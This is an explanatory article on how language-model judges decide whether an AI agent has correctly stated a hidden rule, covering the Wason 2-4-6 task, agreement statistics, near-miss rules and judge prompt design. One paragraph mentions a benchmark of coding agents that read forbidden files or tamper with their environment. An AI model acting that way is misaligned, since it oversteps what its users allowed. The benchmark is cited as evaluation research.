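# Using a language model to judge whether an agent has learned a rule

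## What a learning claim is and what a model judge does

An AI agent is a language model that acts in an environment, observes the result, and acts again. An agent in an environment with unknown rules, such as a puzzle, a simulated machine or an unfamiliar piece of software, may eventually state a rule for how the environment works. This statement, in words or in code, is a learning claim. Researchers often use a second language model, the judge, to decide whether the claim is right.

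Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, studied the same problem with people instead of agents. The experimenter told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule and asked them to find it. Each participant wrote down other triples, with a reason for choosing each one, and the experimenter said whether each triple fitted the rule. Participants announced a rule when they felt "highly confident" about it. If it was wrong, the experimenter told them so and they continued, for up to 45 minutes. The correct rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

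Six of the 29 participants got the rule right on their first announcement. Twenty-two got it wrong, most often announcing some version of "increasing by two", and one never announced anything. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 21 of the 29 eventually found the rule. The instructions had told participants to wait until they were sure, yet more than three in four first announcements were false. Most of the participants who were wrong had tested triples that fitted their own idea. Every triple that increases by two also fits the actual rule, which is that the numbers increase, so they kept being told yes.

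The experimenter's less-discussed job of judging announced rules is what matters here. People stated the right rule as "ascending numbers", as "the figures must be in numerical order", and as a long sentence saying that the second number is larger than the first and the third larger than the second. They also reworded wrong rules. One man announced an ascending series with regular steps, learned that this was wrong, and immediately offered the same rule in other words, saying that the third number exceeds the second by as much as the second exceeds the first. Other pairs of rules looked equivalent but were not. As Wason points out, "the middle number is the mean of the other two" excludes 5, 7, 5, while "neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount" allows it.

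Jhaveri and colleagues had eleven language models try to find hidden rules such as "all even" or "descending". Each game ran for 45 rounds, and in every round the agent stated its current guess at the rule and then tested a triple. Another language model acted as judge. It received each guess, the true rule, and short notes on which phrasings to accept or reject, and answered YES or NO.

Simple string comparison could not have done this job. "All three numbers are even" is correct but does not match the text "All even", while "At least one number is even" is wrong but shares most of its words with the correct answer. Each model played 80 games of 45 announcements under each of three sets of instructions, which makes nearly 119,000 announcements across all models. People could have judged them, but at ten seconds each it would have taken about 330 hours. One of the researchers checked 200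 of the verdicts by hand.

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) uses words instead of numbers and gives the judge a larger role. The hidden rule might be "animal", for example, and the opening examples all vertebrates. The judge rules on each guess during the game, and a verdict of "correct" ends it, so a mistaken verdict changes what the agent does next as well as its score. This study too limited human effort, by having a person label only one guess in each of 1,200 games.

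### How a stated rule can differ from the true one

A stated rule can be wrong in several ways. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, sorted these by treating each rule as the set of cases that fit it. Two rules count as the same if they pick out the same set, whatever their wording. Otherwise the stated rule can be narrower than the true rule, broader than it, partly overlapping with it, or disjoint from it. The table holds the stated rule fixed at "increasing by 2" and varies the true rule. Most of the examples come from Klayman and Ha.

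| Stated rule is... | If the true rule is... | A triple that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| identical | each number is the one before plus 2 | none exists |
| narrower | increasing numbers | 2, 4, 7 fits only the true rule |
| broader | consecutive even numbers | 1, 3, 5 fits only the stated rule |
| partly overlapping | three even numbers | 1, 3, 5 fits only the stated rule; 4, 6, 2 fits only the true rule |
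| disjoint | decreasing numbers | 6, 4, 2 fits only the true rule; 2, 4, 6 fits only the stated rule |

An agent that has seen one genuine example and takes account of it should never state a rule that belongs in the disjoint row, because its rule must at least cover that example. The problems come from the three rows above, where the stated rule is narrower than the true rule, broader than it, or partly overlaps it. A stated rule of any of these kinds is a near-miss rule if it gives the right answer on most cases.

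Whether two rules agree in "most cases" depends heavily on which cases are compared. Klayman and Ha put the share of triples that increase at about one in six when the numbers come from a large range. Almost none of those increase by exactly two. So for triples picked at random, "increasing by 2" and "increasing" agree about five times in six, nearly always because the triple fits neither rule. They agree every time on the triples that a believer in "increasing by 2" tends to try, such as 8, 10, 12. Among random triples that increase, they almost never agree.

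Some near misses differ from the correct rule by a single word. One group of training rules in Jhaveri and colleagues contains both "ascending" and "non-decreasing", which differ only over ties such as 3, 3, 9. The 1960 experimenter accepted "in numerical order" without asking about ties. If the correct rule were one of these two, a judge given that phrase would have to decide whether it allows ties, and the verdict would depend on that decision.

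### Scoring the judge

A claim is correct or wrong, and the judge accepts or rejects it. That gives four outcomes.

| | Claim is correct | Claim is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge accepts** | correct acceptance | false acceptance |
| **Judge rejects** | false rejection | correct rejection |

Sensitivity is the share of correct claims that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong claims that it rejects. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong claims that it accepts, or one minus specificity. This is usually the first number to ask for when deciding whether to believe that an agent has learned something.

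Even a small rate of wrong acceptances can inflate an agent's score when the agent gets many tries. Jhaveri and colleagues count a game as solved if the judge accepts any of the 45 announcements. If a judge accepted 1% of wrong rules, independently each time, an agent that never found the rule would still be credited with solving 36% of its games, since 1 − 0.99⁴⁵ is about 0.36. The true inflation should be smaller, because real agents repeat themselves and a judge that rejects a wrong sentence once will probably reject it again.

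Many evaluations report neither rate. They give raw agreement, the share of all verdicts that match a trusted label, and this can be close to meaningless. Take 100 claims, 90 of them correct and 10 wrong, and a judge that answers YES to everything. It agrees with the truth 90% of the time. Its sensitivity is perfect, its specificity is zero, and it has told nobody anything. (If instead 90 of the claims were wrong, a judge that always answered NO would do just as well.)

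Chance-corrected agreement is meant to catch this. The commonest version, for two raters, is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the two raters gave each answer at their usual rates but ignored the item. For the judge that always accepts, p_o is 0.9 and p_e is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so kappa is 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative kappa means less agreement than expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, and it can handle more than two raters and graded scores.

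Kappa has its own weakness, which appears when the mix of correct and wrong claims changes. In every row below, the careful judge gets nine out of ten correct claims right and nine out of ten wrong claims right.

| Judge | Share of claims that are correct | Raw agreement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Careful | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.59 |
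| Careful | 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.80 |
| Careful | 99% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.14 |

Nothing about the careful judge changes from row to row, and yet its kappa runs from respectable to dismal.

Both problems occur in practice. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as judges on JudgeBench, whose 350 items have labels recording which of two answers is objectively correct. Raw agreement exceeded kappa by 24 percentage points on average. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the labels 66% of the time but had a kappa of 0.28. The same model judged announcements in the number game, where the question is far easier, and its verdicts did much better in a hand check. In *FALSIFYBENCH*, too, most judges had raw accuracy between 85% and 95%, while kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.98.

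The opposite distortion appears in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their instructions. One judge, Gemini-3-Flash, reached a kappa of 0.85 against human labels on whether agents had read files they should not have, but −0.01 on whether they had tampered with their environment. Agents rarely tampered, so nearly every label was "no violation", and a few disagreements over rare cases greatly lowered kappa while raw agreement stayed high. With so few cases of tampering, the low score does not show whether the judge was good or bad at spotting it.

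*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) goes further and argues that agreement statistics are the wrong tool for choosing a judge. They measure whether two raters give the same labels, but when the true labels are known, the judge's accuracy on each class matters more than agreement corrected for chance. This seems right for learning claims in a benchmark, because the experimenter knows the true rule and can count both kinds of error directly. Kappa and alpha are still useful when the label is only another opinion, such as when two judges rate the same claims or a human grader might also be mistaken. Even then, it is useful to report raw agreement as well, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does, so that readers can tell real disagreement from an artefact of imbalanced labels.

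### Three ways to check a claim

One first-year student in the 1960 experiment tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5. After four yeses, she announced that the rule was to start with any number and add two each time. Her claim can be checked in three ways, which don't all give the same answer.

A judge can compare the claimed rule with the true rule. If the claimed rule is "add two each time" and the true rule is "increasing", the claim fails because it is too narrow. This is the most direct check, and it needs someone who knows the true rule. An experimenter knows it, but outside the laboratory there is often no such person. As Wason wrote when discussing his results, "In real life there is no authority to pronounce judgement on inferences".

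A judge can compare the claim with the outcome record, the log of the triples she tried and the feedback she got. The log holds five triples, including the 2, 4, 6 she started from, and all of them fit her rule. A judge that checks only for contradictions will find none and pass the claim. A more careful judge might find that she never tried a triple her rule forbids, and conclude that the log is not enough to decide whether the claim is true.

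Someone can also test the claim's predictions on cases she has not yet tried, which is a held-out test. Her rule predicts "no" for 2, 6, 10. She happened to try that triple next, and the answer was yes, so one new case refuted the claim without anyone consulting the true rule or weighing her choice of words. The test needs a version of the rule definite enough to give an answer for every triple, which a language model can supply by rewriting her sentence as a short program. It also needs triples that can expose a wrong rule, and which triples can do this depends on how the rule is wrong. She would have learned nothing from 30, 32, 34, for example. Passing is weaker evidence than failing because, as Klayman and Ha note, a rule that survives every test so far may still be false, unless the possible cases are finite and someone has checked them all.

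## Deciding what counts as having learned the rule

Before running any check, an evaluator has to decide what "learned the rule" will mean. It could mean that the agent states the rule correctly, that it acts as the rule requires (for example, by picking the right key for a lock), or that the rule it has found is the one the designer had in mind. Experiments with people and language models show that each of these can happen without the others. People often treat them as the same thing because someone who can explain a rule can usually follow it too.

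Psychologists draw a related distinction between performance, which is observed behaviour such as a test score, and competence, which is the general ability behind it. A high score is good evidence of competence only if there is no easier way to get one.

### Succeeding without the rule

Qin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence*, analysed an experiment in which 100 children aged seven to ten had five minutes to open five boxes with a pile of 13 keys. Each box had one or more copies of a shape on it, such as two clouds or four diamonds, and the key with that number on its tag opened it. The children had first watched a teacher explain, wrongly, that keys open boxes of their own colour. The teacher demonstrated on the red box, whose red key also happened to have the right number.

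Sixty-six per cent of the children opened all five boxes. There are 65 pairs of key and box, so a persistent child can finish the task by trial and error. The children then saw pictures of new boxes and chose one of four keys for each, and only 15% chose in line with the true rule.

Qin and colleagues also gave versions of the task to language models, which wrote each guess at the rule as a short program. One agent using GPT-5.2 opened all five boxes and finished with a program that matched numbers if the key had a number, and matched colours if it did not. Matching numbers is the true rule, and matching colours is left over from the teacher's video. This near-miss rule is slightly broader than the true one, but the five open boxes don't reveal the mistake. The program is right about 63 of the 65 pairs. Its only errors are on the blue key with a star and the purple key with an arrow, which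 it predicts will open the blue and purple boxes.

Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) built HERO'S JOURNEY, a text adventure game that scores stating a rule separately from acting on it. The agent reads accounts of earlier quests, then has to defeat a new guardian. In one task the guardian's class determines the size of the weapon needed and its role determines the colour, so a ranger who is also a berserker can be defeated only with a colossal grey weapon. Other tasks involve adding two quantities, spotting an exception, or inserting an extra step such as a ritual before buying the weapon. Four of the accounts in each episode follow no rule.

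To score stating, the researchers ask the agent to describe the rule, and a judge, whose scores agreed well with those of two human raters, gives it 0, 1 or 2 points. To score acting, they multiply the agent's success rate by its efficiency, since an agent that tries every weapon will win eventually. If there are n possible answers and the agent succeeds on attempt t, its efficiency is

$$\frac{n/t - 1}{n - 1}$$

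This is 1 for success on the first attempt and 0 for success on the last. With five possible weapons, success on the third attempt scores (5/3 − 1)/4, or about 0.17. (The paper's worked example gives 0.42 for this case, apparently an arithmetic slip.)

Six models each played eight tasks, giving 48 model-task pairs. Across these pairs, the scores for stating the rule and for acting had a rank correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.85 for seven human participants. So models that stated the rule better tended to act more efficiently. But in a cluster of pairs, the model scored almost nothing for its stated rule and still had a fair amount of success.

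Some of that success is probably luck. An agent that tries the possible answers in random order will sometimes find the right one early. By the formula above, it scores 0.36 on average with four possible answers and 0.29 with six. The table compares some of the models' scores with this guessing baseline. The scores for stating the rule are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Task | Stating | Acting | Guessing in random order |
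|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | class sets the weapon, with one exception | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Llama-4 | class sets the weapon, with one exception | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | class decides what role controls | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | class sets an extra step, role its timing | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

All six models scored between 0.23 and 0.38, about chance level, on the task where class decides what role controls. Gemini's 0.60 on the exception task is less likely to be luck. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models often copy an answer from the accounts they have read. An agent could do well on the exception task without having a rule to report, by finding an earlier guardian of the same class and buying the weapon that worked then.

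GPT-OSS-120B shows the opposite pattern in the last row. Its descriptions were partly right, and it still almost never completed the quest efficiently.

### Stating the rule without using it

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a collection of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a hidden rule transforms them, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) adds five further tests of the same rule. The model has to write the rule as a program, tell valid pairs of grids from invalid ones, invent a new example, repair a broken one, and work backwards from an output grid to a possible input.

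Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, produced the right output grid for 63% to 89% of 400 public puzzles, but passed all five added tests on only 21% to 58% of them. Part of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass every test, since a model with an independent 90% chance of passing each one would pass all five only 59% of the time.

The researchers then looked at cases where the model's program reproduced all of the puzzle's own examples, but the model got one of the other tests wrong. The program agreed with the wrong answer only 21% of the time, and 17% of the time on a set of 50 new puzzles. So in most of these cases the model wrote down one rule but answered as if it were using another, or none. However, a fully correct program has to disagree with a wrong answer, so a low figure is almost guaranteed and does not show how common such lapses are.

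In a smaller but more informative experiment, Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tests and gave it ten new versions of each puzzle's tests. It failed at least once on 15 of the 20 puzzles. Its programs kept giving correct answers, even on thousands of additional examples. GPT-5.4 could state these rules but could not apply them reliably.

Models can also state an arithmetic rule correctly but fail to apply it. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) gave models 214 word problems and asked for the general formula behind each, such as (a − b − c)d. The models then had to apply their own formula to a new problem with the same structure. Qwen3-32B got 191 formulas right. Using those formulas, it solved 181 of the new problems when the numbers were ordinary, but only 90 when the researchers greatly extended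 the scale of the numbers.

Whether the other 101 answers count against the agent depends on what the evaluator wants to know. They matter a great deal if the evaluator plans to rely on the agent's calculations, but much less if the evaluator only wants to know whether it found the formula, since a person who makes a mistake in long multiplication still knows what multiplication is.

A right answer can be just as ambiguous. In another experiment, Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B a step-by-step procedure for addition and asked it to show each step. It got 90 out of 100 five-digit sums right, but it carried out the procedure correctly in only 24 of those.

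### Finding a rule the designer did not intend

ConceptARC is a set of 480 simpler grid tasks, each built around one of 16 everyday concepts such as "inside and outside" or "top and bottom". *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on these tasks, all since overtaken by newer ones. Each model had to return an output grid and state the rule behind it in words. In the text version, a digit from 0 to 9 stood for each cell's colour. In the image version, the models saw pictures, as human participants had in an earlier study. The table shows the percentage of output grids that were exactly right at medium reasoning effort.

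| | Text | Text, with Python | Image | Image, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | – | – | 73.0 | – |

On these figures alone, o3 looks slightly better than people at the text tasks and very poor at the image tasks. The stated rules lead to a different conclusion. The researchers sorted them by hand into three classes. A correct-intended rule captures the concept the designer had in mind. A correct-unintended rule fits all the demonstrations without capturing that concept. An incorrect rule doesn't fit the demonstrations.

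For example, in one task each demonstration grid contains several coloured objects, and the transformation removes the top one and the bottom one. A human participant wrote almost exactly that. Claude wrote that the topmost and bottommost coloured regions should be removed and everything between them should stay. Both rules are classified as correct-intended.

Gemini's rule was to list the shapes from smallest to largest, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. The numbers are arbitrary labels, but the rule happens to pick out the right objects in the demonstrations, so the researchers classed it as correct-unintended. It gave the wrong answer on the test grid. o3's rule was to remove every object of the smallest size, which is incorrect because it does not fit all the demonstrations.

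A new grid showed that Gemini's rule was wrong in this case, but that doesn't always happen. In another task, the solver has to return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the values that occur least often and return the second smallest of them. This rule produced the right answer even though it ignores where the colours are in the row.

The next table shows the percentage of correct output grids that came with each class of rule. The models worked from text and could use Python.

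| | Correct-intended | Correct-unintended | Incorrect | Could not classify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| People | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

About 27% of o3's right answers came with a rule that was unintended or wrong, compared with about 7% for people. The human figure is uncertain because nearly a fifth of the human rules were missing or too unclear to classify. People had also seen pictures, which contain no digits to distract them.

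Intended and unintended rules both fitted every demonstration, but o3 produced the right grid more often when it stated the intended rule. Combining these shares with the ones for wrong outputs gives rates of about 96% for intended rules and about 55% for unintended ones.

In the image version, grading only the output grids instead underestimates how often the models found the intended rule. o3 stated the rule on 40% of tasks but drew the right grid on only 29%, while Gemini stated it on 23.5% and drew the right grid on 5.8%. Quite often, the models had seen the pattern but could not draw the result. Common mistakes were misjudging the size of the grid and misplacing an object.

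All of this assumes that the stated rule is related to how the model produced its answer. Beger and colleagues checked whether each output grid, right or wrong, followed the rule that came with it. More than 90% of the grids they could assess did, for every model and in both versions. This makes the stated rules useful evidence, though a rule can describe an output accurately even if the model didn't use it to produce that output.

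Two other checks show why a single verdict should not be given too much weight. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 of the test grids, the stated rule fell into the same class all three times in only about 55% of cases. The overall rates hardly changed, so a batch of statements is better evidence about a model than any single one. When four people independently classified 192 rules, pairs of them agreed 85% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.70, so a model judge making the same distinction should be expected to make some errors.

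An evaluator who suspects a shortcut can also test for it by changing the feature the shortcut relies on. Beger and colleagues replaced the digits in the original ARC puzzles with symbols such as "&" and "@", which leaves every intended rule intact. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another.

### Whether the evidence points to one rule

Gemini's odd recipe fit everything it had been shown, so it would be unfair to blame the model entirely. Before marking an agent down for missing the true rule, an evaluator should make sure the agent had enough evidence to find it. Zheng and colleagues call this requirement an identifiability condition, and built HERO'S JOURNEY to satisfy it.

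Suppose the agent reads just two accounts. In one, a ranger who was a prophet fell to a large red weapon. In the other, a captain who was a chirurgeon fell to a short purple one. Class (ranger or captain) could determine size while role (prophet or chirurgeon) determines colour, or the other way round, or class could determine both. A third account, in which a ranger who was a chirurgeon fell to a large purple weapon, rules out all but the first possibility, because the size stayed the same when the role changed and the colour stayed the same when the class changed.

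The general condition for this task is that the classes and roles form one connected network, where a class and a role are linked if any account features both. Other rules need other conditions. For example, if chirurgeons are the exception and always require a "great" weapon, the agent must see chirurgeons of at least two classes to tell whether the role or the class is responsible.

To see whether this mattered in practice, Zheng and colleagues varied how much evidence two of the models received. On four of the eight tasks, scores for acting rose until there was enough evidence to identify the rule, then levelled off, even when the researchers doubled the evidence. One would expect this from agents that were working out the rule. On the task where class decides what role controls, scores peaked early and then fell, following how often copying would have worked.

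There is a philosophical objection to all this, which is that no finite amount of evidence ever identifies a single rule. It comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein, and Barman and colleagues apply it to language models. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 plus 57, they answer 125. Kripke's sceptic asks how they know that "plus" did not mean "quus" all along, where

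$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every sum they have done fits both rules. Doing more sums doesn't help, because the sceptic can move the boundary to a larger number.

Saying that the person is disposed to answer 125, and would go on giving ordinary sums if asked, doesn't answer the sceptic. The evidence for that disposition is also finite, so the sceptic can ask how anyone knows it is a disposition to add rather than to "quadd". A preference for simple rules may explain why learners settle on plus, but it doesn't show that plus is what the past cases meant. Kripke's own answer is that a community keeps correcting its members, and this practice settles which answers count as right. Barman and colleagues point out that a model under test has no such community. It is tested against a benchmark, which is a fixed record of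 past judgements.

The argument applies to words as well as actions. If an agent writes "add the two numbers", a judge takes "add" in its ordinary sense because that is how people use the word. Nothing in the agent's past behaviour proves it will do the same with larger numbers.

The problem is more manageable for an evaluator than for a philosopher, because the evaluator can fix a domain, meaning the cases the rule has to cover, and a list of rival rules to tell apart. Plus and quus give the same answers for whole numbers below 57, so an evaluator who fixes that domain doesn't need to tell them apart. If the domain runs up to 999, asking "what is 68 plus 57?" is enough to separate them. With a list of m rules that all differ from one another somewhere in the domain, m − 1 well-chosen cases are enough to single out the true one, since each rival needs only one case on which it goes wrong.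 Barman and colleagues do something similar in their experiments by using arithmetic and geometry, where the right answer to every new case is known in advance.

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) goes further and tells the agent at the start that the hidden rule belongs to one of four families: a weighted sum of several factors, a requirement that all conditions hold, a requirement that at least one holds, or a list of factors in order of priority. The agent has to choose how strongly to intervene in situations from areas such as finance and healthcare. It must work out which family applies, which factors matter and in which direction.

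The learning claim is easy to score because the agent names factors and the evaluator compares them with the true ones. Averaged over eight models, 68% of the factors named were correct, and the models found 61% of the factors that mattered. For Gemini-3.8-Flash, the strongest model overall, 95% of the factors named were correct, but it found only 67% of those that mattered. A single verdict of "right" or "wrong" would hide that its claims were almost always correct but incomplete.

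The rule in this benchmark also changes partway through without warning. In 36% of the episodes where Wang and colleagues could compare agents' descriptions of the rule from before and after the change, the descriptions were the same. A claim that an agent has learned a rule therefore needs to specify when it applies as well as which cases it covers.

A verdict reached by fixing the domain and the rival rules is only as reliable as those choices. Few designers would have thought to list "sort by size, then by colour number" as a rival to "remove the top and bottom objects". The choice of domain can matter even more. For one ARC puzzle with three-by-three grids, two published programs generate further examples. One keeps to three-by-three grids and the other extends the pattern to wider ones, and both are consistent with the original demonstrations. When Beger and colleagues tested the models'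 written rules on the broader kind of example across the whole set of puzzles, only about 3% of the rules passed. The models had learned no less than before, but their rules were now being tested on cases that the demonstrations gave them little reason to expect.

### Choosing a criterion

Which criterion to use depends on what the evaluator wants to be able to say afterwards.

| What the agent does | What the evaluator can then say |
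|---|---|
| Succeeds clearly more often than guessing or copying would allow | It can do this task under these conditions. It may not know any general rule. |
| States a rule that fits everything observed so far | It has one possible explanation. Others may fit equally well. |
| States a rule that gives the same answers as the true rule across a named domain | It has stated the rule for that domain, in whatever words. |
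| States a rule based on the concept the designer intended | It has found the intended idea, which is more likely to hold up when incidental features change. |
| States the rule and also applies it correctly in several different kinds of test | It can both state the rule and use it, at least in tests like these. |

The right standard for a learning claim is usually agreement with the true rule across a named domain. This standard ignores differences in wording and doesn't penalise clumsy execution. Before reading any claims, the evaluator should write down the domain and how to treat near misses. The program that was right about 63 of 65 pairs of key and box would pass a 95% threshold but fail if complete agreement were required. A judge that isn't told which threshold to use will have to choose one itself.

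## Asking a judge whether the stated rule matches the true rule

Judging a claim is easiest in a benchmark, where the experimenter knows the true rule and can show it to the judge. The judge then has to decide whether the stated rule and the true rule cover the same cases. Jhaveri and colleagues published the full prompt they gave the judge in their number game, and it is a good example.

### Building the check

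When an agent had to announce a rule, it could write only one line containing one short sentence naming the rule. The program discarded any reply that contained anything else and asked again. The judge therefore didn't have to search for the claim in a page of reasoning.

In one variant of the game, agents had to announce two rules, one for triples that fit and one for triples that don't. The judge's prompt for this variant includes three steps for extracting the first rule and ignoring the second. Since the agents had to follow a fixed format, a few lines of code could have done this before the text reached the judge.

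Each hidden rule had a short name and a program that decided the cases where the name was ambiguous. For example, the program for "Mixed signs" requires one or two of the three numbers to be below zero, so 0, −3, −4 fits even though it contains no positive number. The judge was given the name but not the program, so it could get details like this only from the guidance.

The guidance is a short note for each hidden rule, listing statements to accept and statements to reject. For "All even", the judge should accept "each number is even". It should reject any rule that allows odd numbers, any rule of the form "at least one even", and any rule that uses divisibility instead of parity. The test games used only 16 hidden rules, so writing these notes took little work. But each note was used in about 7,400 verdicts, so a mistake in one would have affected all of those verdicts. The ban on divisibility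 may be such a mistake. It was presumably meant to exclude rules like "all divisible by 4", but read literally it also excludes "all divisible by 2", which means the same as "all even".

The instructions after the guidance apply to every rule. The judge should compare logical meaning and ignore wording. It should answer NO if the rules belong to different families, such as order and parity, or if one is broader or narrower than the other. This last instruction sets complete agreement as the standard, but it leaves a small gap because two rules from the same family can partly overlap without either being broader. For example, "the last two are odd" and "exactly two are odd" agree on 2, 3, 5, but each also covers triples that the other excludes. A line for such cases would be worth adding.

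Finally, the judge answers only YES or NO. The judge was Llama-3.3-70B, set to always pick the most likely next word so that the same input should get the same verdict.

Jhaveri and colleagues also wrote a stricter judge for a second game, based on a psychology experiment for children. A machine switches on depending on which objects someone puts on it, and the agent has to say which objects matter and how they combine. The judge must check both parts, and any ambiguity or missing detail counts against the agent. For example, suppose three objects matter and the machine switches on when exactly one of them is on it. An agent that writes "an odd number of them" is wrong, because under that rule the machine would also switch on with all three, though the same answer would be right if only two objects mattered.

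### Choosing the form of the verdict

A yes-or-no verdict suits an evaluator who wants to count complete successes, but it gives a nearly correct rule the same NO as a wild guess.

Zheng and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 2 for their adventure game. An explanation scores 2 if it captures how the guardian's class and role combine to determine what the hero must do, 1 if it is broadly right but misses something important, and 0 if the structure is wrong. The prompt gives an example of each score. In the example that scores 1, the agent writes that class and role both matter but that it isn't sure how they interact.

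A finer scale appears in a benchmark that asks agents to recover scientific formulas. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, took published formulas, changed their structure, and had agents find the changed version by querying a simulator. One hidden law, for instance, adds a new term to a published formula for how strongly the ground shakes in an earthquake. The judge places each answer on one of five levels:

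| Score | What the agent's formula contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | nothing valid or related |
| 0.25 | the relevant variables or trends |
| 0.5 | the published formula |
| 0.75 | the published formula and most of the added terms |
| 1 | the complete hidden law |

An agent that recites the formula from memory therefore gets 0.5, so an evaluator can distinguish recitation from both failure and discovery. An average alone hides this distinction. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged exactly 0.50 over 118 problems, but it could have recited the published formula every time, or fully recovered half the laws and scored 0 on the rest. Reporting how many answers received each score would show which happened.

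A scale also leaves open which scores count as having learned the rule, so the evaluator should settle that before looking at the results.

To analyse their word game, Bertolazzi and colleagues had a model sort each hypothesis into Klayman and Ha's five categories, which range from identical to the true rule to disjoint from it. The category shows both whether the agent went wrong and how, and an evaluator who needs a yes or no can count "identical" as yes and everything else as no. This form of verdict seems best when near misses are common, although it gives the judge more ways to make a mistake.

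Evaluators also have to decide whether the judge should explain its verdict. A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that follows the verdict can't have influenced it. The judges used by Zheng and Bertolazzi both give the verdict first, though their explanations still help people who check the verdicts later. A reasoning model can work through the problem before it starts its answer, even if the answer opens with the verdict. Bertolazzi and colleagues ran their reasoning models with little or no reasoning when using them as judges, while Huang and colleagues set their judge's reasoning to a very high level and let it run code.

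If the judge doesn't reason before answering, an evaluator can ask it for a case that fits one rule but not the other before asking for its verdict. A person or a program can check such a case more easily than a paragraph of argument. The evaluator can test whether this order helps by also asking for the verdict first on the same labelled claims and comparing the results.

Rereading the final prompt can also catch text left over from earlier versions. In their published prompt, Zheng and colleagues ask the judge to score three dimensions. They define only one of these, and then ask for reasons that cover four.

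### Generic or rule-specific guidance

In the word game of Bertolazzi and colleagues, the judge sees the true rule and the guess, and has to decide whether they are "semantically equivalent (same meaning, possibly different wording)". The prompt contains no guidance about particular rules, so it can be used for any rule, but the judge has to decide every borderline case on its own. If the rule is "artifact", for example, an agent might guess "man-made object", "tool" or "household item".

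Specific guidance would have taken little work to write, because the 100 games used only five true rules: animal, artifact, body part, food and plant. A note for "animal" could have listed "creature" and "member of the animal kingdom" as acceptable, and "vertebrate", "wild animal" and "living thing" as wrong.

Other benchmarks give the judge a written reference. Zheng and colleagues wrote a reference paragraph for each of their eight tasks. In the task with an exception, one role always requires the same weapon, whatever the guardian's class. The reference paragraph includes this, so the judge knows that the exception is part of the rule. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), agents work out the laws of simulated particle worlds, and the judge compares their explanations with a human-written rubric. The benchmark also measures how well the agent's law predicts new trajectories, so its results don't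 depend on the judge alone.

*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), another physics benchmark, gives its judge the most detailed guidance. Agents explore simulated rooms in which one law of physics is different, but they aren't told to look for the change. The judge has a rubric for each room. It must reject a report that leaves out what triggers an effect or merely matches a few outcomes. It must not demand constants that the agent's units can't reveal, and it may accept a different mechanism if the predictions are the same. The prompt also tells the judge not to fill in missing parts of the law for the agent. This matters because a judge that has just read the right answer can easily read it into a vague report.

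One piece of evidence favours splitting guidance into separate questions. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that do professional tasks, reports that StartupBench used a separate judge session for each rubric item. The resulting verdicts agreed with experts more often than those of a single judge that looked at everything at once. Those tasks are not rule discovery, but the method carries over easily. For the machine game, one session could check the objects in the stated rule and another could check how the rule combines them.

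A drawback of specific guidance is that its writer has to foresee the ways agents will go wrong, and will miss some. If the same person also labels the claims used to test the judge, a mistaken idea about what the rule includes will affect both the guidance and the labels, so the test will not reveal it.

### Measured accuracy

Four of these studies compared their judges with people. The table gives the results for judges that had to match a claim to a known answer.

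| Study | Judge | Claims checked | Who labelled them | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jhaveri, number game | Llama-3.3-70B | 200 | one of the researchers | 198 of 200 |
| Jhaveri, machine game | same model, stricter prompt | 200 | one of the researchers | 199 of 200 |
| Zheng | Qwen3.5-27B | 99 | two hired raters | alpha 0.84 and 0.79 |
| Huang, hidden laws | GPT-5.4-mini | 135 | majority of five experts | weighted kappa 0.84 |
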